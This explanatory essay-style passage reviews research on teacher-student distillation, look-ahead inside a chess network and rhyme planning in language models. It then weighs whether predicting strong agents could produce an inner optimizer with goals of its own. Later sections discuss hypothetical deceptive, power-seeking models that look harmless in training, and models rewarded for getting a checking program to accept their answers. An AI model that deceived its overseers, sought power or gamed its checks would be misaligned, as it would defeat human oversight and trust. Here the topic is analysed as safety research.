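Li and colleagues found that small student models often learned less from stronger teacher models. They trained students of different sizes on the teachers' solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One experiment compared long, exploratory reasoning with short solutions, using two teachers of the same size. Another compared a teacher with 72 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. The table gives the students' average scores, in percent, on five mathematics tests.

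| Student's parameters | After long reasoning | After short reasoning | After the larger teacher | After the smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

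The two smallest student models did better with short reasoning and the smaller teacher, while students with at least 7 billion parameters did better with long reasoning and the larger teacher. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 33.5% after learning from a 32-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. It did best, at 45.9%, with a mixture of one part long reasoning to four parts short.

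Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the experiments and also tested the students before training. Most of the students had performed better before they learned from any teacher, so the original comparison mainly showed which teacher's text harmed them least. Although the original result looks like what we might expect from Vinge's Principle, with weak predictors unable to follow an agent too far above them, there is reason to be cautious about that interpretation.

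Kajitsuka and colleagues don't know exactly why the training did harm. The students had already learned a lot of mathematics and may have forgotten some of it while adapting to a new style. The original experiments also used only problems that both teachers had solved, which made the comparison fairer in one sense but removed the harder problems that only the stronger teacher could have explained.

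The researchers then chose 15 reasoning tasks where teachers did much better than students, and trained each student on every problem its teacher had solved. Training now helped in most cases. When they compared teachers of different sizes, the smallest students still tended to learn more from the weaker teacher in 8 of the 11 tasks where training helped consistently. When they compared long and short reasoning, the same pattern appeared in only 2 of 10.

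On tasks where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, such as sorting words and closing brackets in the right order, the more accurate teacher's students did better or about as well. That teacher's main advantage was solving more problems, which supplied more examples. Its explanations of the problems both teachers solved were not clearly better for learning. Most of these results come from single training runs and small tests, so the counts are rough.

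Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 11 teachers and five students. Each teacher wrote solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers repeated the process three times and averaged the results. The table shows scores, in percent, for six of the teachers and two of the students.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 14-billion-parameter student | 3-billion-parameter student |
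|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 18.2 |

A teacher's own score was a poor predictor of how well its students would do. The smaller student learned most from Qwen-3-8B, which scored almost nine points lower than DeepSeek-R1. But weak teachers weren't generally better, since Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus produced the worst results for every student.

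In all 55 combinations of teacher and student, the student scored lower than its teacher, even when the student was larger. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 10.5 points below Qwen-3-4B-Thinking after learning from it, despite having more than three times as many parameters. A lack of capacity can't easily explain that gap. Five thousand written solutions probably convey only part of what the teacher learned from its own training.

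Stronger models also aren't always better teachers in tasks where models act as well as reason. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared teachers that completed tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each supplied about 8,100 successful attempts at a common set of tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the worst of the teachers at solving tasks but produced the best students at both model sizes tested. Longer attempts weren't the reason, because its longest successful attempts produced weaker students than its shortest ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 also remained the best teacher after the researchers removed all attempts containing explicit error messages.

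Yang and colleagues looked for a way to predict which text would help a particular student model. Training on text that the student already considered very likely improved it little, but extremely unlikely text also worked badly. The most useful text contained tokens to which the student gave a fairly low probability but still ranked near the top of its list. They measured this by dividing the tokens' average rank by their average log loss, and this ratio had an average absolute correlation of 0.86 with students' results.

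Similarly, the Leela network mostly learned moves that it had already ranked second or third. The two experiments used different kinds of training, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. But if student models learn best from steps they were close to producing themselves, a good teacher for a weak model would use only such steps, even if the student could never have found the whole solution alone.

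## Whether predicting strong agents would make a model an optimizer

An optimizer is a process that selects actions or plans by how well they serve some objective. Stockfish is one, since it chooses moves by how much they help it win. A language model in pretraining only forecasts the next token. Still, some writers on AI safety expect that a model which learned to forecast strong agents well enough would end up containing an optimizer, possibly with aims that nobody gave it. The argument goes like this:

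1. Training rewards accuracy on every move.
2. To predict a stronger agent's moves very accurately, a model needs comparable skill at finding moves.
3. In rich domains such as chess, that skill takes search or something like it.
4. Enough training will therefore produce an optimizer inside the predictor.
5. That optimizer may have goals of its own.

Vingean uncertainty suggests an objection to the claim that predicting strong agents would make a model an optimizer. Yudkowsky didn't need to plan the route to predict that his friend would reach the airport. If a model can predict competent agents from their goals, it doesn't need to repeat their reasoning, so it doesn't need to become a planner.

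But Yudkowsky's knowledge let him predict the arrival, whereas training scores a model's predictions of the turns. By the earlier bound, telling a coherent predictor the goal reduces its total loss by only a small number of bits, however long the trajectory is. Most of the further reduction it could achieve comes from working out the moves.

The objection is right about moves that the goal makes obvious, such as the last turn before the terminal. Such moves are common, which is partly why models can predict about half of a chess player's moves without search. The argument for an inner optimizer depends on the harder moves, and on what a model learns from being scored on them.

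### What a hard task can teach

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky answered people who thought a model trained on human text could never become smarter than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples was the list of prime products mentioned earlier, which is harder for a model to predict than it was for its author to write.

He made the same point with hash functions, which turn a text into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint quickly, but for a well-designed function nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its fingerprint. If a web page prints each fingerprint before its text, the model has to predict the text from the fingerprint, which the page's author could not have done.

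Ordinary writing can pose a milder version of this problem. A person may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict as it goes along. People also make mistakes, and predicting a particular mistake can take more insight than making it. Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can reproduce that person's errors without being error-prone herself.

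These examples show that training still rewards improvement after a model has reached human skill, but not that the model will improve. Suppose the hashed text is 20 random lowercase letters. A model that can't reverse the hash has a loss of 94 bits on those letters, and so does a model that has worked out half of a method for reversing it. Training makes small changes that each lower the loss a little, and here no small change helps. Small changes can help in chess, because a model that learns to spot one new kind of threat will predict a few more moves correctly.

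Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the encrypted version of rock-paper-scissors described earlier. In one sense, playing this game perfectly is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a model trained on it wins a third of its games, you can't infer anything interesting about the model from the difficulty of perfect play. Christiano thought the same was true of language models, which are far from perfect prediction and can keep improving almost indefinitely.

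Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, agreed that human text sets no ceiling on a model's intelligence, but he thought parts of Yudkowsky's reasoning were wrong. In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he wrote that brains also try to predict what comes next. Brains and models both have limited resources, so they have to use their computation where it reduces prediction error most. He argued that imagining a mind that could predict winning lottery numbers teaches you little about the people who try to.

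Similarly, Kulveit expected a limited model to put little effort into predicting a person's random slips. But he thought the simplest way to predict systematic errors would often be to reproduce the faulty process behind them, which would mean imitating the person.

Training on general text might put little pressure on a model to learn search. Suppose champions' chess moves make up one token in a million of the training text, and an ability to search would reduce the prediction loss by half a bit on each. The average loss would fall by 0.0000005 bits per token. A minute improvement in guessing common words would lower it just as much and might take far less of the model's capacity. In a model trained only on champions' games, the same ability would reduce the loss by half a bit on every move. Pressure to learn search should therefore be strongest in specialized predictors, or in models so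 large that they have already made the improvements that need less capacity.

In a later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader defended Yudkowsky against Kulveit by arguing that the essay didn't depend on comparing the difficulty of two tasks, only on training continuing to reward a model after it reaches human level. That is a good answer to people who believe models can't surpass human level. But the argument for an inner optimizer needs more support, because its conclusion is that the model will acquire the agent's skill.

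A model's skills may also be very uneven. In dxu and habryka's dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu asks whether a model must reach human-level intelligence internally before its output can match human text. Habryka expects it to develop many vastly superhuman abilities, such as remembering facts and predicting the next token. He also says people learn from feedback to avoid misleading lines of thought, whereas a model thrown off course by something will make the same mistake every time.

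### In order to predict, or by predicting

Christiano also asked whether a model might do its best thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it, having learned to copy useful steps of human reasoning. The training penalty alone can't determine the answer.

He suggested comparing how well a model answers when asked to predict the outcome of a news story and when asked to predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about that outcome. If the second request gets better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying people's steps. These steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people to them.

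Christiano thought each request would do better in some ways, since a model has absorbed a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. He agreed that human steps would add almost nothing to a perfect predictor. But he expected AI to transform the world long before a perfect predictor existed, so he considered the question empirical.

The second request also gives the model more computation, which complicates the test because better answers could come from the extra computation or from the human method. The distinction matters for whether the model has an inner optimizer, since a model that works by copying may write out good reasoning without having a separate planner that decides what to write.

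### Looking ahead inside a chess network

Researchers can test whether a predictor has learned to look ahead by examining and altering its internal calculations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using the network that suggests moves to Leela and running it without the search program.

This network suits the argument because it learned to predict the choices of a stronger agent that searches, although it also learned to predict who would win. It has 15 layers and makes each prediction in a single pass.

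In one of the puzzles, White has to move a knight to g6, and Black can only respond by capturing it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move, even though nothing moves there until two turns later.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker Leela network didn't, which made the solutions more likely to require looking ahead. They then ran three kinds of test.

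The researchers first made a small change to each board, such as adding or removing a piece, that affected the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. The strong network has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them at every layer. The researchers copied the numbers for one square from the altered board into a run on the original board, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became.

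Copying the numbers for the third move's destination in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first and third moves' destinations and the altered square, the largest effect from any square was equivalent, on average, to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

Second, they looked at how this information reached the first move. One component in the twelfth layer often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, had an effect at least as large as cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%.

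Third, they trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. It named that move's destination correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random settings.

The first two tests are the most convincing because they show that the network uses information about a future move. But the researchers chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely and followed only one line of play. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

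Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that a chess network compares alternative lines of play. He used 609 puzzles with two good lines, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. When he disrupted the network's information about the third move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely. We would expect this if the network was comparing the two lines.

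Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and, much more weakly, the seventh, which is the player's fourth turn. The same components seemed to handle similar patterns of moves at different points in the future. But some of them responded much more strongly when a checkmate was coming. Cruz couldn't tell whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

The network can find the right move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have chosen after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first, but the final layers replaced it. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was still working in these puzzles.

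Of the 8,648 such puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied most closely, 87% had solutions involving a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Yet in 97% of cases, the part of the network that forecasts results gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the one the network chose. When the researchers adjusted the calculation to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had gotten wrong.

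Sandmann and colleagues ran the kind of search that generates Leela's training data, and its most visited move was correct in 99.4% of the puzzles. These errors therefore don't come from the training goal, because the network computed the right answer and still failed to predict its target. The researchers think it had learned to favor cautious moves, which suit most positions, and that this tendency overrode its calculations in unusual ones.

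### A few moves of look-ahead and general search

A general search can consider more candidates when a problem is hard, follow a promising line as far as necessary, and switch to a different objective. Leela's search program can do the first two by running the network repeatedly. A single pass through the network always uses the same 15 layers, so it can't run for longer on a harder position. This is consistent with the decline with distance that Cruz measured, and with the earlier finding that a Leela network solved fewer forced checkmates as they got longer.

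There is also no evidence that the network could use its look-ahead for another purpose, such as trying to lose as quickly as possible. It has learned something like searching a few moves ahead in some tactical positions. This supports the claim that predicting a searching agent can teach a model to look ahead, but gives much less support to the claim that enough training will produce a general-purpose optimizer.

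A model can also be good at a task without learning the method a programmer would have used. Sandmann and colleagues cite a study in which language models did arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb. A chess network could likewise combine some real look-ahead with thousands of patterns, and improve by learning more of either.

### Planning a rhyme

Planning can help a language model even when it only has to predict the next word. In a discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of its researchers gives the example of answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" To predict that the answer begins with "An" and not "A", the model must already represent the word "astronomer".

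Anthropic's researchers found planning over a longer distance in 2025, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features are patterns of internal activity that researchers can associate with concepts. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

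When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". They also inserted the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with that word. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, but their method may have missed some.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. An internal representation of the future word has to cause the model to write that word, and it has to cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it. Being able to read the future word from the model's internal numbers is not enough. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, you can predict what it will write several steps ahead, but it hasn't planned anything.

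One experiment tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" reliably. Inside that model, features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared, and switching such features off made it worse at choosing "an". Amplifying such features in the middle-sized models corrected many of those models' mistakes.

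The couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, and the researchers could often change its rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. The model seemed to represent the sound it needed without building the line around it, though some features did lead it to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

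Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models have separate planning abilities rather than one general planner. They suggest that a model learns to plan where planning lowers its loss enough to be worth the capacity, and only after it has used up simpler ways to improve. We would expect much the same from Kulveit's argument about limited resources.

Larger models may plan more. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes programs that try to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal numbers. The programs did better at the line break than just after it, and in the Gemma-3 family this advantage grew from 11 percentage points for the model with 1 billion parameters to 38 for the one with 27 billion. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, that alone doesn't show that the models used the information to plan.

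### Predicting a goal and having one

Suppose a predictor does learn to search. To forecast a chess game, it has to look for good moves for whichever player is about to move, White on one turn and Black on the next. If a preference for White winning affected its forecasts, they would be less accurate. Moving a tenth of the probability on Black's good moves to blunders would increase its log loss by about 0.15 bits every time Black played well.

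A predictor that is stronger than the player also has to predict the player's weaker moves instead of giving its own best ones. In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, titotal imagined a future language model trained on every human chess game. titotal thought it would focus on modelling the psychology of someone like Magnus Carlsen and would lose badly to Stockfish. If such a model found a brilliant move that Carlsen would miss, it would lower its prediction loss by expecting him to miss it.

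A model can therefore work out what an agent wants without wanting it too. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) rely on this in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, their proposal for using powerful language models safely. They draw on the "prediction orthogonality thesis" of a writer called janus, which they take to mean that people can steer the same predictor towards many different objectives by changing what they ask it to predict. For example, the same model could continue a game in which Kasparov is trying to win and one in which he is letting his nephew win.

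Hubinger and colleagues also assume that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each forecast as accurate as possible without aiming to make later ones easier. A non-myopic predictor might forecast an exchange of queens because the rest of the game would then be easier to predict. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward this, because the model's next input is the move the player actually made, whatever the model forecast.

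*How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes, however, that a transformer predicting a later token can use calculations it made at earlier ones. Training therefore shapes the earlier calculations to help with later predictions, and the model may give up a little accuracy on the current token to gain more on later ones. This is a kind of planning, but it affects how the model uses its own computation, not the text in the training data.

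Training scores only a predictor's forecasts, so none of this proves that a trained predictor has no goals. Hubinger and colleagues write that a language model could internally be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world, an agent trying to minimize its own loss, or a deceptive agent seeking power. A deceptive agent might predict text accurately because it had worked out that this would help it later. On the training data, it could look the same as a harmless predictor.

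They think a plain predictor is a more realistic training target than most, because accurate prediction is such a simple objective. This is an argument about what training is likely to produce, and nobody has confirmed it by looking inside a large model. The chess and rhyme experiments show that models represent future moves and words, but they don't show whether a model prefers any particular state of the world.

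The distinction also becomes less reassuring when people act on the forecasts. A program that plays the moves it expects from Kasparov will appear to be trying to beat you, even if it has no preference about who wins. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the more worrying example of a model trained to predict agents that seek power. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this danger, writing that a predictor would never take over the world to get more computers for making predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would. Much of their proposal is therefore about making sure the model predicts trustworthy people and not dangerous AI systems.

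A goal that a model takes on in this way depends on what it has been reading. *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token* (May 2026) compares a language model to a player who has to guess where a photograph of a road was taken. If the photograph shows a sign saying "Welcome to Poland", the player will probably guess Poland. Similarly, one user writing a story with GPT-3 found that whenever he called for a helicopter, the model provided one, because it took the request as evidence about what kind of story this was.

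The post's main argument is about a case where predicting becomes more like acting. The internet now contains a lot of text by language models, so new models have to learn to predict it. The easiest way for a model to predict a similar model may be to work out what it would write itself. A commenter extended this to planning and tentatively suggested that a model could use its own planning machinery to represent the other model's, instead of building a second version.

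If that is right, we couldn't always separate the part of a model that predicts plans from the part that makes them. But using the same machinery for both wouldn't mean that the model shared the goals of the agent it was predicting. A chess player uses the same skill to find her own moves and to predict her opponent's, but she doesn't want her opponent to win. The post also points out that the model would be learning from the text of earlier models, and that changing the context could easily distort its picture of itself.

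Another argument that models could have goals compares them with people. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* cites predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain organizes itself by constantly trying to predict what it will sense next. If the theory is right, learning by prediction can't rule out having goals, since people have them. However, people also feel hunger and pain, which may be the source of many of their goals. The May 2026 post makes a similar point, that humans, unlike pretrained models, also learn by reinforcement.

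### Models that also learn from results

Most leading models are no longer pure predictors. Developers first train them to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini go through both stages. For reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, developers also use problems whose answers a program can check, and reward the attempts that reach the right answer.

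Sandmann and colleagues compare a reasoning model to Leela's network. The model guides a search through possible chains of reasoning, as the network guides a search through possible moves, and training then uses the successful chains to update the model. A model that writes down its reasoning can also try an approach, reject it and start again.

The five-step argument, which was meant to get from accuracy on each move to skill at reaching outcomes, isn't needed for models trained by reinforcement learning, because that training rewards outcomes directly. In pretraining, a model that fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a" will still find "an" in the text and can carry on from there. If the model is generating the text itself, it has to continue from the "a" it wrote. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may be under more pressure to plan when they suffer the consequences of their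 own poor planning. Some evidence from outside language supports this. Other researchers have found planning inside networks that learned by reinforcement to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

In 2024, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the abilities of a model trained only on human text an academic question, because developers were already adding so many other kinds of training. The dispute about prediction has continued even so. Later posts that link to the essay include two by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, "Foom & Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard" from June 2025 and "Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI" from February 2026.

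Rewarding a model for results makes it more likely to become good at reaching them, but we can't infer from this what the model wants, if anything. Training strengthens whatever led to a high score. In a model that solves math problems, that could be a desire to get the answer right, a desire for the checking program to accept it, or just a habit of going over each line twice. All three would earn the same reward as long as the checking program made no mistakes.
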